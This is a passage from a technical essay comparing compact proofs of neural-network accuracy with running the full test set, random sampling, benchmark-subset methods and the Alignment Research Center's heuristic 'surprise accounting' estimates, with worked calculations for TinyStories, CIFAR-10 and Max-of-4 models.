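*Interactions between crosscoder features* gives an explicit bound on this error for the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream. Every active feature contributes to the weighted sum. The estimate keeps only the contribution with the largest absolute value, which comes from the dominant feature.

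Suppose three features contribute 3, −0.5 and 0.2 to a ReLU neuron. The neuron outputs 2.7, and the dominant feature alone would give 3, so the error is 0.3. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error is at most the sum of the absolute values of the dropped contributions, which is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The bound can be much looser. If the contributions are −1.8, 1 and 0.9, the neuron outputs 0.1 and the dominant feature alone gives 0, so the error is 0.1 but the bound is 1.9. The TinyStories models use GELU, a smoother function whose slope never exceeds about 1.13, so the bound would be about 13% larger for them.

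To turn this into an error at the next layer, the checker multiplies it by the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the stream. The part due to feature j, at a neuron where feature i is dominant, is the interaction metric:

I(i, j) = (length of the neuron's output vector) × |contribution of j| / S.

S is the average size of the activations at that layer. The researchers divide by S to compare layers, but the proof doesn't need it.

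Filan asked why checking pairs is enough, when three or five features might interact in ways that no pair does. Gross replied that the group size is a choice. Without checking pairs, the proof would have to treat every active feature as if it were the strongest, so 100 active features would each come with 99 full-size error terms. Checking triples gives a tighter bound but a longer proof. Gross sees pairs as a sensible default, and a large interaction metric shows where the network needs closer study.

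### A trial on children's stories

For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. They found that very small models trained on these stories write fluent English. TinyStories-Instruct-33M was trained on a variant of the dataset in which each story follows instructions, such as a summary or a list of words to include. The model has four layers and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. *Interactions between crosscoder features* trains crosscoders on the model's activations at 17 points, with 1,536 features, about 20 of them active per token.

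In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, and the other 70% went into the error. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training objective, equal to the average size of the non-dominant contributions multiplied by a strength λ. With this penalty, they could raise the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations. Raising it further made the reconstruction less accurate.

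| Penalty strength λ | Dominant feature's share | Increase in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | none |
| 1,000 | 80% | about 20% |
| 2,000 | 92% | about 25% |

They also measured how much of the model's performance remains when each neuron in the second layer receives only its dominant feature. Over 10,000 tokens, with λ = 200, the dominant features alone kept 63% of the performance that the crosscoder's full reconstruction preserves, compared with 10% without the penalty. Stronger penalties damage the reconstruction itself. At λ = 1,000, the full reconstruction of that layer preserved only half as much performance as it did without a penalty.

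The penalty didn't make the features harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature and then used it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. With the penalty (λ = 1,000), it correctly identified 88% of the tokens that activated the feature and 92% of those that didn't, compared with 90% and 91% without the penalty. Pairs of features with a high interaction metric often make sense too. The top pair is a feature for "liked" and a feature for "loved".

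The trade-off between reconstruction error and the dominant feature's share was much the same in the Pythia family of language models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters. It was quite different in a network that does modular addition, the task Yip and colleagues studied. In that network, reconstruction failed once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron there combines a sine and a cosine, both of which carry necessary information. For such neurons, the researchers suggest keeping the few strongest features and calculating their interactions separately. An exact calculation is feasible only for a few features because the work grows exponentially with their number.

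These results are still far from a proved score. The researchers describe the bounds as non-vacuous within a given MLP layer. Their evidence is the dominant feature's share and the reconstruction error, which concern the size of the error inside one layer and don't bound the model's loss. For the full model, the bound is still vacuous. The reconstructions also get worse with depth. They scored above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last, on a scale where 1 means that swapping in the reconstruction does no harm and 0 means that it does as much harm as deleting the layer's features. The checker takes the implied score from the last layer, so the proof would start from a poor estimate even if it could bound every later error tightly.

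The 63% is encouraging, but it can't be used in the proof because it is an average measured by running the model, not a worst case. The researchers also chose the dominant feature at each neuron separately for each token. In the current proof, g_v depends only on the strength of feature v, so it can't vary with which other features are present. They expect that the proof could be extended to allow this, because the same features tend to dominate together across many tokens.

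### Attention and layer normalisation

Nobody has yet written out the proof for the attention and normalisation layers. An attention head computes a score for each pair of positions in the text by multiplying a query vector from one position by a key vector from the other. In an appendix to *Interactions between crosscoder features*, the researchers compute the network's average activations at each position and use the crosscoder only for the difference from that average. The score then splits into four parts:

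- The average query with the average key gives the head's general preference for near or distant positions.
- The average query with a token's own features shows which tokens attract attention from everywhere.
- A token's own features in the query with the average key usually add about the same amount to every score, and softmax ignores such a constant.
- The features at one position with the features at the other show which specific combinations attract attention.

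The last part is a sum over pairs of features. Each pair has a coefficient that depends only on the weights and the crosscoder, so the checker can compute the coefficients once and reuse them for every token. In the researchers' example, one pair has a much larger coefficient than any other, which suggests a proof might need to treat only a few pairs exactly. It would still have to bound the sum over the remaining pairs, which may be another case of structureless noise.

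This deals only with where a head attends. The researchers have not yet worked out how to bound the information the head then copies. They haven't considered layer normalisation in detail, and mention training networks without it as one option.

### The length of the proof

Even without a finished proof, one can estimate how long it would be. Let T be the number of tokens in the dataset, d the width of the residual stream, L the number of layers, v the size of the vocabulary, n the number of features and k the number active per token. Leaving out constant factors, brute force takes T·L·d² operations, since each layer multiplies every token's vector by matrices with about d² entries. The crosscoder proof takes about

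T·(k·log n + k·d + v·d) + n²·L·d² + R.

The terms in brackets are the work for each token: k·log n to read its list of features, k·d to decode the list, and v·d to compute the output scores. The next term is the pairwise check, which Gross estimated at the number of features squared times the compute for a forward pass. R is the extra work needed for interactions that the pairwise check handles badly, and its size is unknown.

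If R is small, the proof is much shorter than brute force, provided that the square of the number of features is well below the number of tokens (n² < T) and the vocabulary is small compared with width times depth (v < d·L).

The TinyStories model easily meets the first condition. It has 1,536² ≈ 2.36 million pairs of features, and *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) puts the TinyStories dataset at 480 million tokens, about 200 times the number of pairs. The number of features could rise to almost 22,000 before the pairwise check took as long as brute force.

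It fails the second because the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, while d·L is only 3,072 (the configuration file confirms four layers and a width of 768). Computing the output scores therefore takes more work than all four layers together. The formula overstates the problem, because brute force also has to compute the output scores, and a transformer layer has about 12d² weights, not d². The table gives the FLOPs with these corrections.

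| Step | Brute force | Crosscoder proof |
|---|---|---|
| Running the four layers | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | none |
| Computing output scores | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Checking pairs of features | none | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Decoding feature lists | none | 0.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ |

The compression ratio is only 1.7, and the same compute could run the network on 58% of the stories. The output layer limits the ratio to 1 + 12·d·L/v, where d is the model's width, L is its number of layers and v is its vocabulary size. Eldan and Li report keeping only the 10,000 most common tokens, and a vocabulary of that size would give a ratio of about 4.6. The limit is higher for larger models because they have more layers for each vocabulary entry. A model with a width of 8,192, 80 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 would have a limit of about 62, although it would presumably also need many more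 features. With a million features, the pairwise check alone would take a trillion forward passes, each on one token.

The checker can avoid most of the output computation by multiplying the output matrix by the last layer's decoder once, which gives a table of each feature's effect on every output score. For each token, it then adds up 20 columns of this table, which takes 768/20 ≈ 38 times less work than multiplying by the full output matrix. This raises the compression ratio to nearly 60.

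For a small model on a large text dataset, the main problem is the error rather than the proof's length, and reducing the error will probably lengthen the proof. Checking every triple of features would take 3.6 billion forward passes, more than seven times as many as brute force, so a proof could check triples only in a few places.

### The same calculation for ten thousand images

For CIFAR-10's test set, by contrast, the output layer takes almost no compute because there are only ten classes. But if a crosscoder describes each image with one list of features, T is only 10,000, and the pairwise check takes longer than running the network on every image once there are more than 100 features. With 1,536 features, it would take 236 times as long. A hundred features is ten per class, which seems far too few to describe how a network recognises photographs.

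The limit is looser for a network that processes images in pieces. A vision transformer that cuts each image into 64 patches processes 640,000 patches over the whole test set, which would allow 800 features.

Counting a full forward pass for each pair may also overstate the work. In an MLP layer, the checker can compute each feature's contribution to each neuron once and then compare features neuron by neuron, which takes far less work per pair. For a layer of width 768 with 3,072 neurons, the break-even point for 10,000 images would be about 3,500 features instead of 100. This estimate covers only the interaction error in MLP layers, and the work of carrying errors through the rest of the network would lower the break-even point.

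## The case for simply running or sampling the test set

Anyone who wants a network's exact accuracy on a fixed list of examples can run the network on the list, which takes well under a second for CIFAR-10. On this view, nobody needs a compact proof to learn the score unless each run takes a lot of compute, and even then a random sample gives a close estimate for a fraction of the compute.

### The cost of running CIFAR-10

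Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained a convolutional network with 1.97 million parameters from scratch and used it to label the whole test set in a total of 3.29 seconds on one Nvidia A100 GPU. That time runs from when the program first read the training data to when it produced the test predictions, and excludes a warm-up run and up to several minutes of one-off compilation. To reach 94% accuracy, Jordan ran the network on six shifted or mirrored versions of each test image, so the 3.29 seconds include 60,000 forward passes on test images.

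Testing takes very little of that time. The program goes through the 50,000 training images 9.9 times, and training on an image takes roughly three times the computation of a forward pass. Training therefore takes as much computation as about 1.5 million forward passes, or 150 times as much as running the model once on each test image. A single pass over the test set, which gives an accuracy of about 93.2%, should take around 0.02 seconds. Testing was also fast on older software. *A Comparative Measurement Study of Deep Learning as a Service Framework* (2018) gives a test time of 1.09 seconds for Caffe, an early neural network library, on a graphics processor.

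On a network like Jordan's, a compact proof saves time only if it can be checked in less than a fiftieth of a second. Gross's remark to Filan that running every example can be obscenely expensive was about running a large language model on all the texts it will ever see, not a list of 10,000 images.

### Sampling from a finite list

Suppose a tester draws n images at random from the N on the list, without replacement, and runs the network on those. If the network's accuracy on the full list is p, the share of correct answers in the sample has a standard error of

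SE = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ].

The first fraction is the usual formula for a sample from an unlimited population. The second is the finite-population correction, which shrinks as the sample covers more of the list and reaches zero when n = N, because sampling every image leaves no uncertainty.

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of p. Setting 1.96 × SE equal to one percentage point and solving for n gives

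n = N·p(1 − p) / [ (N − 1)(0.01/1.96)² + p(1 − p) ].

For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, p(1 − p) is 0.0475, so n = 475 / (0.2603 + 0.0475) ≈ 1,540. Without the correction, n would be about 1,820. A tester who has no estimate of the accuracy should either plan for p = 0.5, which requires the most images (4,900), or run a few hundred images first to estimate p roughly.

The same 1,540 forward passes prove an accuracy of only about 15%, because the network gets about 1,460 of them right and a proof must count every example that wasn't run as wrong. Proving 94% by running examples takes 9,400 forward passes. The sample supports the same figure with a sixth of the computation, but with a one-in-forty chance that the true accuracy is more than one percentage point below the estimate.

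A larger sample can make that chance as small as needed. The table shows how many examples it takes to estimate a 95%-accurate network's accuracy to within one percentage point.

| Examples on the list | Sample for 95% confidence | Sample for a one-in-a-million chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 650 | 920 |
| 10,000 | 1,540 | 5,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,820 | 11,200 |

For a list of a million examples, sampling at 95% confidence takes about 1/550 of the computation that brute force does, and the required sample barely grows as the list gets longer. A compact proof meant to save computation has to compete with sampling, as well as with running the model on part of the list and counting the rest as wrong. The group-operation proofs of Wu and colleagues show how hard this is. Their lower bounds on accuracy average 50.4%, but in the time their checker takes, one could run the model on about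 4,900 of the 14,400 input pairs and estimate its accuracy to within 1.2 percentage points.

### Predicting a score from a few questions

People who test language models already rely on running only part of a benchmark. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks and cites evidence that, for several popular benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions give results close to the full score.

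Many of these methods try to improve on a random sample by using the results of earlier models. A well-known example, tinyBenchmarks, cuts the 14,000-question exam MMLU to 100 questions with an error of about 2 points, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). It uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that assigns each question a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. *Scales++* (2025) notes that tinyBenchmarks required the results of 319 existing models. For a model with 70% accuracy, a random sample would need about 330 questions to get the same average error. Random sampling alone would therefore reduce the number of questions about 40-fold, and choosing them carefully reduces it by a further factor of about three.

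Zhang, Dorner and Hardt doubt that the choice of examples matters much (*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, 2025). They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, including the photograph collection ImageNet, and let each method run a new model on only 50 examples. Drawing the 50 at random and fitting a regression to earlier models' results reduced the average error by 37% compared with using the sample's mean. This beat most of the methods that pick their examples carefully.

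But the regression only works if the new model resembles the earlier ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) measures how large the error can get when it doesn't. The paper's method picks questions that are informative about the total score and overlap little with each other, then predicts the total with a regression. The experiments used 30 earlier models and 10% of the questions on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average error in percentage points, first when the earlier models resemble the new ones, and then when the earlier models come from the weaker half and the new ones from the top 30%.

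| Method | Similar models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen questions with regression | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks (its combined version) | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Random sample, plain mean | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Random sample, corrected predictions | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The method in the last row, which Zhang and colleagues introduced to benchmark prediction, predicts the new model's result on every question from earlier models' results. It uses these predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a model gets 90% of a small sample right, and the predictions average 92% on the sample and 88% on the rest of a long list. The sample was probably about 4 points too easy, so the estimate is 86%. If the predictions are useless, the estimate is roughly the plain mean. This method is the safest of the four, but it improves only slightly on the plain mean.

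Plain random sampling usually gives small errors but occasionally gives large ones, as Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found on 70 benchmarks in *Random Is Almost Enough?*. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so an unusually easy subset raises all their scores, and testing more models doesn't average this out. They propose drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average over a larger pool. With 10% of the questions on 44 text benchmarks, this lowers the average error from 3.2 to 2.7 points. But the chosen subset is no longer a simple random sample, so the formula for the standard error doesn't strictly apply to it.

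None of this research establishes a fixed fraction of a test set that is always enough. Ling, Lin and colleagues conclude that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark, and that telling two closely matched models apart may take almost the full set. They still expect researchers to run complete benchmarks for formal reporting, and think smaller sets save work mainly in the repeated tests during development.

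### Where each run is expensive

These savings matter most when one example takes minutes or hours, which happens mainly with AI agents that work through a task in many steps using software tools. Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, and that a single pass over the GAIA benchmark with a leading model can cost $2,829. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports a cost of $4,000 for a benchmark of long computer-use tasks. Costs will probably rise as benchmarks move to longer tasks, since the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the compute an agent needs grows in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person.

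Running fewer tasks saves money almost in proportion. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) finds that a subset with 10% of the tasks uses about 10% of the tokens. In *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running a selected 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, cuts the cost of evaluating one agent from $225 to $47. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead stops a run once a predictor can forecast the outcome with confidence.

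Agent benchmarks are often short, though, and sampling a short benchmark saves little unless a wide margin of error is acceptable. The leaderboard's version of SWE-bench Verified has 50 tasks. For an agent that solves about half of them, a random sample of 25 tasks gives a margin of 14 points either way, and reducing that to 5 points takes 45 tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) ranks agents using 44% to 70% fewer tasks by running only those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. This mostly preserves the ranking, but predicted scores become much less reliable when the new agent uses an unfamiliar scaffold, the software that manages a model's tools, memory and retries. An accuracy theorem is about the score, so a method that preserves only the ranking can't replace it.

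Lightweight local models can also be slow to test. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that its full set of experiments would take 200 days, and used random subsets to cut this to about 7. It tested 200 of the 1,319 questions in a school mathematics benchmark, which leaves a margin of error of up to 6.4 percentage points. This was acceptable because the paper was studying speed, memory and energy use.

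Compact proofs would be most useful for expensive evaluations, but that is also where they are furthest from being achievable. An agent's success depends on a very large model and on the files, websites and programs it works with, and a theorem would have to cover all of these. Agents also behave differently from one run to the next, so even running every task once doesn't give an exact score. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which success can drop from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent has to succeed in all eight runs.

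### Rare failures and hand-picked samples

Defenders of proofs can reply that a sample can miss rare failures. Gross told Filan that handling every edge case is one reason to want proofs. If ten of CIFAR-10's test images trigger a particular failure, a random sample of 1,540 will miss all ten about 19% of the time.

The problem is much worse for failures that happen once in 100,000 inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating such a rate with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million runs. They reduce this number by exploiting the way failures cluster. They generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7.

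Their program starts with uniform sampling, then shifts towards the values that produce failures and weights each result to correct for the shift. At best, it needs 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling for the same precision. It can't make the shift until it has found some failures, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem with too few of them. A failure that no early run hits could therefore go unnoticed, whereas a valid proof has to account for it.

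The argument from rare failures gives no reason to prefer a compact proof when the whole fixed list can be run. Brute force identifies every image on the list that the model gets wrong. A compact proof of 95% accuracy on 10,000 images gives less information, because it allows up to 500 wrong answers and doesn't show how serious they are. The argument applies to inputs that aren't on the list, but an accuracy theorem about the list doesn't cover those either.

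A second reply is that sampling requires trust. The confidence figure holds only if the sample was random and the network was fixed before the draw. A developer could pick 1,540 images that the network gets right and report 100%, and the report would look the same as an honest one. A proof prevents this because the checker counts every omitted image as wrong. A buyer or regulator can get most of the same protection by drawing the sample themselves after the developer hands over the network. If they can run the network on the whole test set, they don't need to rely on a sample at all.

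Proponents' remaining reply is that they want proofs mainly as a measure of understanding, not as a faster way to get a score. Gross wants a target that a powerful optimiser can't game, and neither a full run nor a sample explains why a network gets its answers right. Brute force takes only 0.02 seconds, so a proof that needed a tenth of the computation would save almost no time, but it would still be evidence that its author had found something the images have in common. A full run even helps, because it gives the true accuracy, which is needed to calculate how tight a proved bound is. The practical objection therefore succeeds against compact proofs as a way to find a test score, but it leaves open whether they are the best way to grade an explanation. Estimates that use the network's structure are an alternative way to grade explanations, and researchers can judge them directly against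 sampling.

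## The case for estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, supported the first compact-proof study but considers provable guarantees unworkable for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC argues that proof is too strict a standard. A proof has to bound structureless noise even when the noise doesn't matter, and ARC sees this as an example of how hard it is in mathematics to prove a lack of structure. For instance, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros.

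### Independent until shown otherwise

ARC proposes replacing proofs with heuristic estimates, which are best guesses calculated from the network's weights. The method assumes that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a relation. For example, the same approach estimates that 1/10 of the decimal digits of π are zeros.

Suppose a network has ten components, each of which fails on 5% of a test set, and the network labels an image correctly only if none of them fails. Someone who knows only this can prove an accuracy of at least 50%, because in the worst case no two failures fall on the same image. A heuristic estimate treats the failures as independent and gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If someone then shows that all ten components fail on the same blurry images, the estimate rises to 95%. The 50% bound still holds, but the 60% estimate, though wrong, was closer to the actual accuracy.

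ARC also wants its estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means making them without assuming that unseen inputs behave like the ones already seen. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with an estimator that checks a hundred inputs and counts only those hundred. Suppose a network correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 images chosen at random from CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Sampling gives an accuracy estimate of 95%, while the same runs prove only that accuracy on the full test set is at least 9.5%. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation of the network would count the other 9,000 images at the one-in-ten rate of random guessing, giving 18.5%. To justify a higher estimate, it would have to use the weights to explain why the network succeeds.

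### Surprise accounting

To grade an explanation, ARC asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries one bit. The score is a sum, and lower is better:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. If we treat TRUE as the correct label for each, the inputs form a small labelled dataset on which the circuit has 100% accuracy.

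| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| One half is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output has a 50% chance of being TRUE, so its surprise is 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input combinations, so knowing the last gate reduces the surprise of each TRUE output to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits. Knowing the pattern of NOT gates raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%, which reduces the total surprise by barely more than the 15 bits needed to describe the pattern. The last explanation reduces the surprise to zero, because a statement or its negation is always true.

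In surprise accounting, ARC compares the bits used for the explanation to proof length and the bits still unexplained to tightness. Both are in bits, so they add up to a single score, whereas there is no agreed way to rank a short, loose proof against a long, tight one. Partial understanding can also improve the score. Knowing that the last gate is an OR proves nothing about the circuit's accuracy, but it removes more than half of the surprise. However, the number of bits depends on judgement. Counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that an AND gate was equally likely.

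The size of a dataset limits how well an explanation can score. If a network had a one-in-ten chance on each CIFAR-10 test image, getting 9,500 right would carry about 28,800 bits of surprise, or 3.6 kilobytes. An explanation that takes more bits than this scores worse than no explanation. For a network the size of Jordan's, the limit is one bit for every 68 weights. A correct account of how a network recognises photographs might well take more, in which case 10,000 images are too few for it to score better than no explanation.

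### An estimate for the Max-of-4 network

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, applied the approach to the same model that Gross and colleagues studied. The calculation roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. According to ARC, the resulting estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are. The true accuracy is 99.92%, while the bounds average 95% for the cubic proof and 70% for the best sub-cubic one.

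The two results aren't directly comparable. Wu estimates "soft accuracy", the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, and uses only sequences of four different numbers. This leaves out 9% of all sequences, including difficult ones such as 49, 49, 50, 49. We should also expect an estimate to be closer to the true value than a bound, because it can err in either direction while the bound has to stay below the true value.

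### Estimates against random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has held its estimates to the more practical standard of being at least as accurate as random sampling with the same compute. In its "matching sampling principle", ARC conjectures that this is possible for every kind of network, provided the estimator gets a suitable short explanation of the particular network. ARC noticed that the explanation could just state the answer, so it requires the estimator to handle many randomly chosen questions about the network. Accuracy on a fixed test set is a single number, so whoever writes the explanation can run the test set and copy in the result, a loophole that compact proofs don't have.

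The best results so far are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights on inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They calculate statistics of the activations at each layer from the statistics at the layer before, without running the network. These statistics are called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the covariances, and higher orders measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The calculation drops all cumulants above a chosen order K.

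For a fixed depth and a sufficiently small target error, the algorithms' advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. In experiments at width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they started to do worse than sampling when K reached 4. These comparisons count FLOPs, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms are often slower in wall-clock time, since nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware.

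The method does especially well on rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using the compute of 5,695 forward passes. A random sample of 5,695 inputs would almost always contain no such event.

Depth remains a problem for these estimates. In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd opened a public competition to improve them, and ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries in the first main phase, which used networks with 32 layers, tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the entries (jamesrahenry, 2026), describes an improved estimator that used only the weights, but its squared error was still about eight times that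 of a carefully designed sample. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

Training makes the task much harder because it can make specific high-order statistics important, and the algorithm drops them. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks for testing explanations. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

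| Parameters | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | far less compute than sampling |
| 32 | 98.5% | about the same as sampling |
| 432 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, a few operations give the error rate of about one in 13,000, which would take tens of thousands of samples to measure. ARC estimates the total surprise at about 40 bits, mostly because two pairs of coefficients are equal to within one part in 2,048. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

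In the 432-parameter network, ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. Its researchers used this idea to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate. They still couldn't use their understanding of the trained network to estimate its accuracy well, and they would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network.

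Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for trained networks with 8,320 parameters, so in one sense proofs have progressed further. But these proofs would fail ARC's test badly, because with the same compute as the cubic proof, an estimate from about 500 random sequences would typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, while the proved bound is off by more than four.

Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that every computational phenomenon very likely has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding one for a neural network is tractable, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

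### Estimates for a list of photographs

Unlike a bell curve, CIFAR-10's test set has no formula. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list data without a formula as an open challenge. They also cite Fischer and others, who summarised image data by statistics for each class and used these to train small networks.

In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC suggests fitting a distribution to the examples and then calculating the network's average output over the fitted distribution. ARC considers it acceptable to learn about the data from samples because the data wasn't optimised to fool anyone, whereas training may have optimised the network to look good. ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

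Such an estimate would measure accuracy on the fitted distribution, not on the listed images. Even with a perfect fit, a 95%-accurate network's score on 10,000 images would typically differ from its accuracy on the distribution by about 0.2 percentage points.

Compute is a bigger obstacle. In the rare-event experiment, the estimate took as much compute as 5,695 forward passes, more than half of what is needed to get an exact score by running a network of that size on 10,000 images. The advantage on rare events also doesn't carry over to a fixed dataset of 10,000 images, because any event that occurs there has a frequency of at least 1 in 10,000.

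### Proving one part and sampling the rest

Some contestants got better results by combining weights-based analysis with sampling. One team in jamesrahenry's survey analysed the early layers from the weights and used the result to correct a sample, which reduced the error by 17.6%. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), from the second phase, describes a weighted average of a weights-based estimate (75%) and a sampled one (25%) that was more accurate than either alone.

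Gross and Filan discussed a similar mixture for compact proofs. Someone would prove what the structured part of the network does and use random sampling to bound the structureless part. Gross said he thinks of heuristic arguments this way, though ARC sees them differently. He wanted to know how much tighter the bounds would get as the number of samples grew, and was looking for someone to work on that question.

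In the Max-of-4 network, the leftover part of the attention table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Filan suggested computing a random sample of about the square root of the total, which here is 64 entries. If all 64 are small, the prover can be 95% confident that at most about 185 of the 4,096 are large. The only randomness is in the prover's draw, so this holds even if someone chose the weights to mislead the prover, as long as they couldn't predict the draw.

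Even 185 large entries could ruin the bound. The last number in every sequence attends to itself, so every sequence uses one of the 64 entries on the table's diagonal, and all 64 could be among those 185. To prevent this, the prover would have to draw entries in proportion to how often the inputs use them.

Gross also raised the problem that different paths through the network share matrices. The vectors that represent the numbers feed the attention table, the copying table and the direct path. If the prover reuses the same sampled entries for all three, one unlucky draw can invalidate all three bounds, so the prover shouldn't multiply their chances of failure. Adding the chances is always valid, so three bounds that each fail at most 5% of the time are all true at least 85% of the time, and taking more samples for each bound raises that figure. This doesn't show that the leftover errors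 cancel, because errors from a shared matrix might push the output in the same direction along every path. The prover still has to add up their worst cases or argue that they cancel. Gross thought that a naive version might work but hadn't gone through the details.

A mixed scheme would produce a statement such as "with 95% confidence, the accuracy is at least 90%". A random sample of test images supports the same kind of statement, so sampling is the baseline for a mixed scheme, as it is for a compact proof.

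### Leftovers that shrink with scale

Physicists have a different way to deal with fine detail, called renormalisation. They describe a system at coarser and coarser scales, averaging out some detail at each step and tracking how much the rest still matters. They call effects that shrink from step to step irrelevant, and can safely ignore them at large scales. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose applying this method to neural networks.

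If a prover could show that the structureless part of a network shrinks in this way, the error terms would no longer have to grow at every layer, as they do in the crosscoder proof. But Greenspan and colleagues offer a research agenda, which does not yet give compact proofs smaller error terms. They describe its aim as "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" for when fine detail is safe to ignore. They also leave open which scale to use. Physics has distance and energy, while a language model has several candidates, such as context length.

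### Rules for combining results

Gross told Filan that he started with proofs partly because their foundations are more solid. Mathematicians have long agreed on what counts as a proof and how to combine proofs. For example, one can combine bounds for the two halves of a test set by averaging them, without checking whether the two arguments are independent.

An estimate can depend heavily on whether it accounts for correlations. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. If they always occur together, it is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. An estimator given only the three separate probabilities would output 10⁻¹⁸.

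ARC has been looking for general rules for how an estimate should change when someone supplies another argument. In a research update on work done mostly in 2023, ARC tried to formalise one candidate, the principle that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", although its researchers say their opinions about what qualifies are strong enough to guide their work.

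On a fixed test set, researchers can compare an estimate with the exact score. A single close match may be luck, or may come from adjusting the assumptions until the estimate agrees with the known score. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy substantially, then averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies of the model, which would be quick on CIFAR-10. A proved bound doesn't need this test because it holds regardless of how it was found.

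## How far below brute force a proof can go

Every proof about a fixed list of examples has a minimum length, however well its author understands the network, because the checker has to read at least part of the list. For CIFAR-10's test set, this minimum is so low that no proof is likely to come near it. In practice, the limit depends on how many images a single argument can cover, and nobody has found arguments that cover many photographs at once.

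### Labels

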